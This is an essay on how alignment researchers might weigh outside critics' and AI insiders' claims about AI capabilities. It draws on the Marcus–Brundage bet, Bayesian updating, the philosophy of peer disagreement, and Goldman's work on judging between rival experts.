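# How to weigh outsider critiques of AI capabilities against insider confidence

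## Insiders, outsiders and the kinds of claim they make

Most public claims about what artificial intelligence can and cannot do come from two groups. Since at least the 1960s, when Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's promises, philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists have argued that machines lack something human thought depends on. The people who build AI systems have often replied that the missing ability is a few years off. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, have to base their plans on estimates of what these systems can do now and will do soon. Few of them can check every claim themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust each group.

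On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI after six years, bet on a disagreement of this sort. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, among them following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, and the winner picks the charity for both sums. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he puts his chance of winning above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. The two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

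On the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 people gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). By September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" (*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, 2026), but he is a party to the bet and the judges have yet to rule. Whoever wins, someone reading the terms in 2024 had to decide how much weight to give each of two well-informed people who disagreed sharply.

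### Who counts as an insider

An insider here is someone who builds or trains frontier AI systems (the most capable of their time), or who works closely with those who do. Brundage was an insider because he worked closely with such people. His last post at OpenAI was adviser on the company's readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work. An outsider, such as Marcus, judges AI from another discipline, such as philosophy, linguistics or cognitive science, without building frontier systems.

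Plenty of insiders are skeptics. Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded his own company, AMI Labs. In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he said that the next breakthrough will not come from large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word of a text. He grants that they excel at code and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable, but argues that most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his example that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. LeCun considers LLMs a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), and his company builds the "world models" he recommends instead. So he has a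 commercial stake in his skepticism, just as the heads of the LLM companies have one in their optimism. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he has called one of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, "deluded".

Andrej Karpathy, a programmer who helped found OpenAI, was a skeptic for a shorter time. In October 2025 he said that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) puts the two statements side by side. Karpathy had hands-on experience both times, so experience alone did not prevent a bad forecast.

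Some outsiders rate current systems more highly than LeCun does. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answers yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Leon Bergen is a linguist, and Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, is closer to the builders. As Johnson describes their argument for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance in olympiads, and revolutionary discovery. They say frontier models have reached the first two, and hardly any human reaches the third. Models make things up, they argue, but people have false memories and nobody denies them general intelligence for that. Much depends on how intelligence is defined. LeCun could accept every fact in the comment and still refuse the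 label, because he cares about driving and the comment does not count motor skills as part of intelligence.

Knowing whether a speaker is an insider or an outsider is therefore not enough to judge a claim. Surveys have measured how the groups differ on average, but a reader usually has to assess one claim from one person, and the kind of claim matters at least as much as who makes it.

### Four kinds of claim

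A present-failure claim is a claim that current systems fail at a stated task. Insiders make these too. In January 2026 Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, said of novel discoveries, "I don't think models are there yet" (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries*). The Decoder reported the mathematician Terence Tao's estimate that AI could solve one or two percent of open problems with minimal human help. A fair test on a current system can refute a claim like this, and most of the disagreement is over which model, how much computing time and how many attempts a fair test requires.

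A later success does not refute Weil's January remark, which may well have been right at the time. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the company's researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that its team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Anyone who quoted Weil's remark in October was therefore describing systems that OpenAI had already surpassed. Claims of present success need just as much checking. Bubeck had earlier posted about ten "open" problems that OpenAI's models had solved, and many readers thought the models had produced new proofs, when they had mostly found existing answers in the literature. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* recounts this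 and reports Bubeck's later count of more than ten solutions that were new.

An impossibility claim, that a kind of system can never do a stated thing whatever its scale, is much stronger. The linguist Emily Bender told TIME that expecting a machine-learning system to "learn stuff that's not in its training data" is expecting magic. One clear success would refute this, but no number of failures could prove it, since the next system might succeed. Both sides have to agree beforehand on what would count as a success. Suppose a model writes a proof that appears nowhere in the literature. Bender is wrong if the proof counts as new because it was not in the training data, but right if it counts as a recombination because every step resembles one in some textbook. If critics choose between these readings after seeing the result, nothing can refute them. Chen and colleagues object to this habit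 in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, where they criticize hypotheses that "retreat before each new success".

People can check a dated forecast once its deadline passes, provided its condition is precise. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs an AI developer among other companies, guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". On 31 August 2026 he said that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus set the two forecasts side by side and observed that Musk had quietly moved the date. Marcus is right that the date moved, but "smarter than any one human" is loose enough that a determined defender could argue for years about whether it had been met. A condition such as completing eight of ten tasks, as decided by a panel of judges, leaves less room for argument. Even then, one miss does not refute a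 forecast that came with a probability, because someone who is 91% sure should expect to be wrong about one time in eleven.

The last kind of claim is about understanding. These claims concern what goes on inside a system and may imply nothing about its behaviour. Bender and Bubeck debated whether LLMs understand in March 2025 at the Computer History Museum in California. Bender argued that LLMs learn only the form of words, and that a chatbot's output makes sense because its human readers supply the sense. Bubeck answered that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) records that he also thought benchmarks could not show it, and that one has to probe a system in conversation. So the two agreed that test scores would not settle the matter. Evidence about a model's internal workings might settle it, if they first agreed on what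 would count as understanding inside a model.

De Toffoli and Duede make a related argument about human understanding in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof must give people insight, and that the recent AI proofs have not done so. No correct output could count against that view, and the view gives a safety researcher no reason to expect the next model to be less capable.

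People run these claims together, often under one slogan. Bender and her co-authors coined "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a model that strings words together without regard to meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates at least seven claims that now go by the name. One is that LLMs are Markov chains over tokens, simple random processes that pick each fragment of text based on the ones before it. A second is that their competence is brittle pattern-matching, and a third is that they use the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning. Experiments can provide strong evidence about the second claim but much weaker evidence about the third. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled a 2026 post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a joke mocking the slogan, but many readers thought he was insulting the models.

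### Good scores and useful work

Critics and practitioners often misunderstand each other because one group is thinking of scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to test AI systems, and the other is thinking of performance in a job. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher at Epoch AI describes giving AI systems pieces of his own work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rebuilt the web interface of a complex economic model. The interface ran, but it had so many factual errors and missing parts that he called it unusable. He gave a 10% chance that an AI would get it right on the first try by the end of 2026, and 50% by late 2027.

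Benchmark tasks usually have a clear statement and a checkable answer, and much paid work has neither. Rob Wiblin, who presents *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, ranks the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it are unusual, such as simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, goes further and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim is about jobs and is compatible with almost any benchmark score, so it doesn't imply that models are weak.

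In late 2026 the strongest AI systems do best on work whose answers a computer can check. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the communities that maintain the proof-checking language Lean have verified the proof (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "genuinely amazing", but he stressed the months of human guidance and doubted that the method would carry over to fields without formal checking. His point about guidance seems less general than he makes it, given what Bubeck said about the Navier–Stokes team. His doubt about other fields is harder to dismiss, because the weaknesses that critics still report (invented facts and trouble with messy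 projects or the physical world) occur mostly where no such checker exists.

Both kinds of error can be harmful for alignment researchers. A team that underrates the systems may not build a safeguard until after the model that needed it is in use. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. A team that overrates the systems may trust one model to check another's work when it cannot do so reliably, or spend scarce years on dangers that are still far off. The team also cannot correct for a known bias in one direction, because over the 18 months to October 2026 most forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders expected it slightly too soon, according to Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost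 everyone underestimated it*.

### Putting numbers on trust

Bayes' rule turns a piece of evidence into a change of belief, and it is simplest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 75% is the same as 3 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, the claim is that current systems cannot do some task, and it starts with a probability of 50%. A critic who is pessimistic about AI in general would say this 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so hearing it from the critic raises the probability to 60%. A laboratory's own head of science would say it 40% of the time when it is true and only 5% of the time when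 it is false. The ratio is then 8, and the probability rises from 50% to 89%.

This is why Weil's admission deserved more weight than the same words from a habitual critic. Likewise, if the gloomy critic declines to say that the systems fail, that is evidence that they can do the task, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4. Two people's ratios can be multiplied only if the second person adds independent evidence, so ten critics who all cite the same failed demonstration provide little more evidence than one.

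Estimating such ratios requires a track record, and there are two common ways to score one. The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes ten predictions about AI, five at roughly 80% and five at roughly 20%. With perfect calibration, about four of the 80% predictions and one of the 20% predictions should come true. But five is a small sample, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer of the 80% predictions come true about a quarter of the time, if the events are independent.

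Someone who gives each of those ten events a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if five happen, but hasn't distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score takes that distinction into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. (Some versions add up both outcomes, which doubles every score.) An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If four of the five events given 80% happen and one of the five given 20% does, the forecaster averages 0.16, while someone who always says 50% averages 0.25. If Brundage wins his bet, a 91% forecast of that result will score about 0.01 and the Metaculus crowd's 17% will score about 0.69. If he loses, the scores will be about 0.83 and 0.03.

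## What philosophy says about disagreement between equals

Track records only help once some forecasts have come due. Until then, as with the Marcus–Brundage bet, a reader has to weigh the opinions without them. Philosophers have spent about two decades on a simplified version of this problem, which they call peer disagreement. An epistemic peer is someone as well informed as you are and as likely to be right on the question. Philosophers ask how much you should change your mind when you learn that a peer has studied the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion.

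### Splitting the difference

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) starts with a restaurant bill. You and four friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. You work out in your head that each share is $43, but one friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed, each of you was right about half the time. Neither of you is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that you should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely, and even philosophers who reject his general position tend to agree with him about this case.

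The equal weight view extends this verdict to every kind of disagreement and holds that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends it by arguing that the alternative has absurd consequences. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races by eye, and nobody tells you the results. If you could be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you could conclude that you had been right about seventy times and were clearly the better judge. It would be absurd to conclude this without seeing any results.

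Elga counts someone as your peer if, before working through the question, you think the two of you would be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed. The same approach covers people who are better or worse judges than you. If you expected in advance that your friend would be the one who was wrong in 80% of your disagreements in hot weather, you should be 80% confident of your own answer when you disagree on a hot day.

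On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your opinion when a peer disagrees. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen noticed that people who knew all his arguments, and were as good at judging them as he was, still rejected his political beliefs. He was inclined to think that he had "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lacked. Christensen replies that van Inwagen's only evidence for the insight was the disagreement itself, which his opponents could cite just as well.

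A more careful steadfast argument is that evidence may permit more than one reasonable conclusion, so two people can disagree without either having made a mistake. Christensen answers with an example of two doctors who have examined the same patient. One puts the probability of diagnosis A at 65% and the other at 35%, and the treatment for A is excruciating. If the first doctor admits that the evidence supports the second's estimate just as well, it is hard to see what justifies the treatment. That answer is convincing when the estimates are this far apart, but less so when one person says 70% and the other 68%, because the difference would change hardly any decisions.

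Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One peer reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. On the equal weight view both should move to 50%, as though they had done equally well. In another case the evidence supports only 30%, but both peers misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. If they settle on 80%, the equal weight view says that belief is now rational. Kelly thinks two people cannot make an unsupported belief rational just by learning of each other's mistaken conclusions.

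On his own total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and people's opinions about it, and the weight of each varies from case to case. The opinions typically count for something. A mathematician who finds a correct proof, and then watches one colleague after another reject it, should become less sure of the theorem. If enough peers form their opinions independently, those opinions outweigh the original evidence almost completely.

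Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, replies that equal weight is a rule for handling one piece of evidence, the fact that a peer disagrees. Following it does not make the resulting belief rational, since someone who misread the original evidence still has to correct that mistake. He adds that a third party who can see that the evidence supports 20%, and who learns that one peer said 20% and another 80%, should end up below 50%.

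Alignment researchers who listen to a critic and a lab scientist argue are usually third parties of this sort, so it matters little to them whether Kelly or Christensen is right. If they can run the disputed test themselves, both philosophers agree that their result counts alongside the two opinions. If they can't, they have only the opinions to go on, and both think 50% is then a reasonable response to 20% and 80%.

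### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Much more depends on Christensen's Independence principle. Under this principle, when you judge how far to trust someone's belief about a claim, you must set aside the reasoning behind your own belief about it. Otherwise you could argue that the claim is true, so anyone who denies it is mistaken and their denial is no reason to doubt it. A layperson could use that argument to dismiss every expert in a field.

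People on both sides of the AI debate argue this way. A critic who believes that language models only recombine text hears an engineer say that a model reasoned through a problem, and concludes that fluent output has fooled the engineer. The engineer, who believes that models do reason, concludes that the critic doesn't understand modern AI. Each dismisses the other's judgment by assuming an answer to the question they disagree about. When LeCun calls Amodei "deluded", listeners should trust Amodei less only if LeCun has grounds other than Amodei's opinion of language models. If both camps ignore the principle, every exchange makes them more confident, and listeners don't learn which is more reliable.

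Independence still leaves many ways to discount an opinion. In one variant of the restaurant case, your friend says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks you can safely keep your answer because you have checked it against the total, a kind of check that seldom goes wrong, and your friend evidently hasn't. In another variant, you have worked out the shares several times with pencil and paper and then a calculator, and a friend who claims to have been just as careful still gets $45. You know that you aren't joking or drunk, but you can't be as sure about your friend. This reason for trusting your answer doesn't depend on the answer being $43, and as Christensen points out, you could have given it before seeing the bill.

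In AI disputes, that suggests discounting people only for reasons you had before hearing their conclusion. A critic who has not used a language model since 2024 deserves less weight on what current systems can do, and so does an executive whose company is about to sell shares. Being "obviously wrong about reasoning" is not such a reason, because it is a judgment of the conclusion itself.

Christensen also considers people who disagree about one thing after another. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the rest are right 1% of the time. If your almanac and a stranger's disagree about one fact, either could be wrong. If they disagree about seventeen in a row, at least one of them is almost certainly an unreliable almanac, and if you have special reason to trust your publisher, you can go back to believing your own. Someone who watches two AI commentators contradict each other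 for the seventeenth time has no such reason to trust either one, so they learn that at least one is very unreliable, but not which.

If equal weight means suspending judgment whenever peers disagree with us, which they often do, it seems to leave us with few firm opinions about anything controversial. *Disagreement* (2012) sets out this argument, and the usual reply is in its subtitle, "A Good Peer Is Hard to Find". In Elga's version of that reply, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum. They disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Once Ann sets all of that aside, she has no definite opinion about how good Beth's judgment is, so equal weight does not require her to change her mind. Elga accepts that in practice this means deferring most to people who already share your views on related matters.

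Christensen is less sure that Ann has no basis for judging Beth, since she still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks the reason to revise one's view weakens gradually as the two sides share less common ground. A linguist and the head of an AI company can disagree about almost as many things as Ann and Beth, including what language models learn, what benchmarks measure and whether intelligence needs a body. But some forecasts about AI reach their deadlines, and both of them can then see who was right without accepting the other's theory, so they cannot plausibly claim to have no neutral way to judge each other.

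### Averaging and multiplying

Suppose a practitioner gives 80% to the claim that a laboratory's next model will pass some stated test, a critic gives it 20%, and you regard them as peers. The average is 50%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying the odds instead. The practitioner's odds are 4 to 1 and the critic's are 1 to 4, so the product is 1, which is again 50%. For two probabilities p and q, their rule is:

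combined probability = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The two methods come apart when the opinions are not mirror images of each other.

| First opinion | Second opinion | Average | Odds multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 20% | 55% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |

In the last row, the rule gives a probability above 80%, although neither person is more than 80% sure. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy and consider it a strength of the rule, though it can look like a mistake. Suppose both people started from even odds. The practitioner then saw early training results that were four times as likely if the model was going to pass than if it was going to fail, and the critic found equally strong evidence of a pass by testing the previous model. Neither knows what the other found. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would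 multiply the likelihood ratios and get 4 × 4 = 16. Odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. Averaging the two people's probabilities would give only 80%, which in effect throws away one piece of evidence.

This works only if the starting odds were even. Two people who each give a fair die a one-in-six chance of landing on six have odds of 1 to 5. Multiplying those gives 1 to 25, or less than 4%, which is plainly wrong, because neither of them has any evidence about this particular roll. The remedy is to divide each person's odds by the odds they started from, which leaves only what their evidence contributed:

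combined odds = starting odds × (first odds / starting odds) × (second odds / starting odds)

The odds for the die then stay at 1 to 5. Two opinions of 80% combine to 94% if both people started at 50%, to about 98% if they started at 20%, and to 80% if they started at 80%. So it is useful to ask people what they thought before they saw their evidence.

The evidence also has to be independent. If the practitioner and the critic have read only the same test report, the combined answer should stay near 80%. It might rise a little, because their agreement makes it less likely that either misread the report. Christensen makes this point about two peers who are 92% and 91% confident. The first should end up more than 92% confident, although averaging would lower that person's confidence.

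Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident, and Kelly concludes that he should sharply discount the opinions on both sides. The same goes for fifty linguists who learned the subject from the same few teachers.

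*Updating on the evidence of others*, a later paper on the same rule, reports in its abstract that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts. But for a symmetrical split such as 80% against 20%, multiplying helps no more than averaging. The rule is most useful when people from opposing camps agree. A critic and a lab scientist probably share less evidence than two critics do, so their agreement should move a listener further.

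### Whether a critic and a practitioner are peers

By Kelly's strict definition, insiders and outsiders are almost never peers. Two people are peers only if they have seen the same evidence and arguments, and nothing suggests that either is more reliable in the field. An insider may have seen unreleased models, failed training runs and internal tests that were never published. An outside linguist or developmental psychologist may know decades of experiments on how children learn language, and how often a test of some ability turned out to measure something else.

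Easwaran and colleagues doubt that it is always clear what sharing evidence would mean. They give the example of chicken-sexers, who, as philosophers tell it, can sort male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how. If two of them disagree about the same chick, they may have responded to different cues, and neither can tell whether they did. An engineer's feel for a model after months of daily use is similar. It is real evidence, but it is hard to pass on and, as Karpathy's forecast about agents showed, far from infallible.

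Elga's looser definition requires only that the two people be equally likely to be wrong if they disagree. People can meet it with different evidence, as two pollsters do when they survey separate samples of the same size. They can also meet it for one claim and not for another. Someone who ran a current model this month is usually more likely to be right about whether it fails at some task than someone who reasons from how such models work. A philosopher may be better at judging whether an argument shows that no language model could ever do something, because philosophers have more practice at finding hidden premises. Neither background is an obvious advantage in forecasting what models will be able to do by a given date.

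Some of these disputes may also be partly verbal, such as the one between Bender and Bubeck over whether language models understand. Suppose Bender gives a 10% probability that a model understands a certain story, and Bubeck gives 90%. If they mean different things by "understands", they are judging different claims, and the average of 50% is not the probability of either one.

A simple check is to ban the disputed word and ask Bender and Bubeck to predict whether the model will still answer correctly if someone reverses the story's ending or asks what a character wrongly believes. If they make the same predictions, they agree about the model's behaviour and differ over a word or over something hidden inside the model. A safety researcher who cares about behaviour then has no conflicting predictions to average. If their predictions differ, those are the numbers to combine. People can also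 seem to disagree because they use different standards of success. One person may call a task solved when the model succeeds once in ten attempts, and another only when it almost never fails, even if they agree about everything the model does.

### Deferring to experts in general

A reader who has followed the arguments about AI will also have an opinion, and has to decide how much weight to give it. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that your own conviction should count no more than one other peer's, and much less than an expert's. Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues for trusting your own reading of the arguments more often than Lewis recommends.

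Lewis's best argument is about symmetry. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, his peer, is 40% sure. They have told each other everything they noticed. A bystander who knows only their opinions and that they are peers should say 60%, and over ten thousand such trees he would do better by averaging their opinions than by leaning towards either of them. Adam knows just as well as the bystander that Beatrice is his peer, so he should say 60% too. If Adam protests that he has seen the shape of the leaves, Lewis answers that his 80% already takes the leaves into account, and leaning on them again would count them twice. The benefit of averaging grows with the number of people. If their errors are independent, the average of a hundred guesses has about a tenth of the expected error of a single guess.

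Yudkowsky replies that a field full of clever people can still get things wrong if nobody who could correct the mistake gains by doing so. His main example is the Bank of Japan. He sided with economists who thought it was creating too little money, at enormous cost to the country, and friends asked how he could know better than a central bank. The bank later changed course, and growth picked up. He had only judged which economists had the better argument and noticed that the bank's governors did not lose money by being wrong. Stock traders do lose money when they are wrong, so he would not expect to beat them. Lewis agrees with him about that, and opens with the example of a mother who should not bet against Google's shares.

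Lewis asks people who debunk experts, "How are you better?" Ideology may bias economists, but it also biases amateurs, who know less economics. Most people who believe they have seen through a profession are wrong, and cranks nearly always have a story about why the experts ignore them. Lewis suggests showing the experts any evidence you think is decisive. If they change their minds, you were right about its strength, and if they barely change them, that is a reason to trust it less. Yudkowsky would rather find out how good his judgment is by making bets, running small experiments and admitting mistakes quickly.

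For AI, the better policy depends on the claim. Anyone with access to a current model can test many claims about its failures in an afternoon, so there is little point in deferring to others on them. Nobody can yet test a forecast for 2030, and a reader's own impression is one more untested opinion. For such questions, Lewis recommends finding the relevant class of experts, believing whatever they converge on, and having little confidence in any answer if they are divided. But insiders and outsiders disagree partly about which of them is the relevant class, and Lewis's method gives no way to settle that.

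Deference also has a downside for the group. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one person at a time, with each person blending their own observation with the average so far. The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the truth. If everyone after the first person bases 90% of their guess on the earlier average, the first guess still makes up about two-thirds of the average after a hundred people. Lewis's remedy is to keep two numbers. Adam can report 80% as his own reading of the evidence, so that others can use it, and act on 60%. Similarly, a team of alignment researchers can preserve their independent estimates by writing them down before anyone speaks.

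Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that because many philosophers reject equal weight, anyone who holds the view should, by its own standard, become less sure of it. Christensen partly concedes this, telling 3:16 AM that he suspects he is "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be" (conciliationism is the family of views that includes equal weight). The problem weakens the exact rule of splitting the difference more than the broader lesson that a peer's dissent should typically lower your confidence, which Kelly accepts even though he rejects the rule. A recent defence, *More hope for conciliationism*, grants that philosophers have not settled whether evidence of our own possible errors should change our beliefs about the world, but argues that if it should, conciliation probably follows.

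Most of the disputants therefore agree that confidence should usually fall when a peer disagrees, but not on how far. They say much less about who counts as a peer. Elga declines to answer, calling it a "huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter". For AI, the answer has to come from facts people can check without first taking a side, such as the signs of expertise that the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists and the accuracy of each speaker's earlier forecasts.

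## How a non-specialist can judge between rival experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can assess two experts who contradict each other in the way a juror can assess a witness. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether the witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman's novice has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust them enough to use them, and can't become an expert before having to choose. Most alignment researchers know too much about machine learning to be novices in that field, but many are novices in linguistics or the philosophy of mind.

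Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that a non-specialist might use to judge between rival experts: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

### What a novice can check

An expert's argument usually rests on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice has no way to verify. For most people, the claim that a test's questions had leaked into a model's training data is esoteric, whereas anyone can check whether a chatbot miscounted the letters in a word. A novice can still follow how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every piece of the other's evidence and never gets an answer in return, Goldman counts this as a sign of greater knowledge, though not a conclusive one. Quick, fluent replies are a weaker sign, because coaching can produce them too. In AI disputes, a non-specialist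 can check whether critics respond to the newest results that the other side cites, and whether a lab's scientists respond to the failures that critics publish.

None of this works unless the experts give their reasons. An executive who says only that outsiders would agree if they saw the next model gives them nothing to assess. The Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, calls authority without visible reasoning "black-box expertise" and argues that it makes real experts harder to identify.

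Agreement from other experts is easy to count and easy to misread. Suppose expert X endorses a claim and then expert Y does too. Goldman shows that the evidence from both is:

combined likelihood ratio = X's likelihood ratio × (probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true / probability that Y agrees with X if it is false)

If Y is a disciple of X who believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds no evidence, because Y would agree whether or not the claim is true. The same holds if Y agrees with X 80% of the time regardless of whether the claim is true. But if Y agrees 80% of the time when the claim is true and only 40% of the time when it is false, Y's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true.

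A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose each expert's opinion alone has a likelihood ratio of 3. Ten experts who repeat their leader's view have a combined ratio of 3, while two opponents who reached their view independently have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 = 9. A novice who started at even odds should then give the majority's view a probability of 25%. Goldman gives the example of creationists, who would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

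Experts can judge a claim independently even if they have spoken to each other. One expert can start from another's reasons, look for objections the other never considered, and accept the claim after answering them. A linguist who reads Bender's argument about language models and tries hard but fails to refute it with a current model adds some evidence that a linguist who merely repeats the argument does not.

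Goldman treats degrees, prizes and other appraisals by third parties as another form of agreement. Institutions certify people who have mastered what they consider a field's methods and basic facts, so a doctorate in linguistics shows that linguists think well of someone's linguistics, but little about whether that person can predict what a larger model will do. Even the highest prizes don't settle disagreements between experts. LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who, unlike him, consider advanced AI a serious danger to humanity.

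An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap is large, but it may not all be bias, since companies may have chosen to study the more promising drugs. Goldman advises novices with nothing else to go on to prefer an expert without a conflict of interest, if there is one. In AI there often isn't, since insiders may own shares and critics may have books to sell or rival companies to run. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, suspects that people often find every available expert open to possible bias. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to notice. Researchers who compete for money may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and asking more of the same researchers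 will not reveal it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. He argues that a novice can check some of an expert's old answers without sharing the expertise, because a statement that is esoteric at one time can become obvious later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Whether a dated forecast about AI was right can become obvious in the same way. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer that the person knows something, without learning what it is.

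Luck is more likely to produce a good track record in AI forecasting than in predicting eclipses. Goldman's best examples are questions with a huge number of possible answers, such as which steps will land a spacecraft on the moon, and nobody answers those correctly by guessing. Many AI forecasts are yes-or-no questions. If 1,000 commentators each tossed a coin to answer five of them, about 31 would get all five right, and those 31 would get the attention. The track record also has to be for the same kind of question. Someone who has built three excellent models may have no record of predicting when AI will replace accountants.

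*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling a dispute between experts for themselves, because training gives the experts too great an advantage. But it proposes giving up the search for a general way to choose between them. For AI, that pessimism seems right about esoteric arguments but too strong about forecasts with specific dates, which a novice can often check without help.

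### Doing the work and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about that work with the people who do it. Interactional expertise comes from long immersion in a field's community, and reading a few papers is not enough. Collins had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one test, he and a physicist in the field each answered seven written questions about it, and nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist. Seven of the specialists could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

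A critic who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a stored copy of the internet would fail a test like this in machine learning, and an engineer who thinks linguists spend their time correcting people's grammar would fail it in linguistics.

Different claims about AI require different mixtures of expertise. To show that a current system fails at something, a critic needs access to the system, enough skill to use it well, and contributory expertise in testing, which many psychologists have and many engineers lack. To show that no system of a certain kind could do something, a critic needs at least interactional expertise in machine learning, in order to know which systems that kind includes. For example, a proof about a model that reads a text once and answers immediately may not apply to one that writes out pages of intermediate steps.

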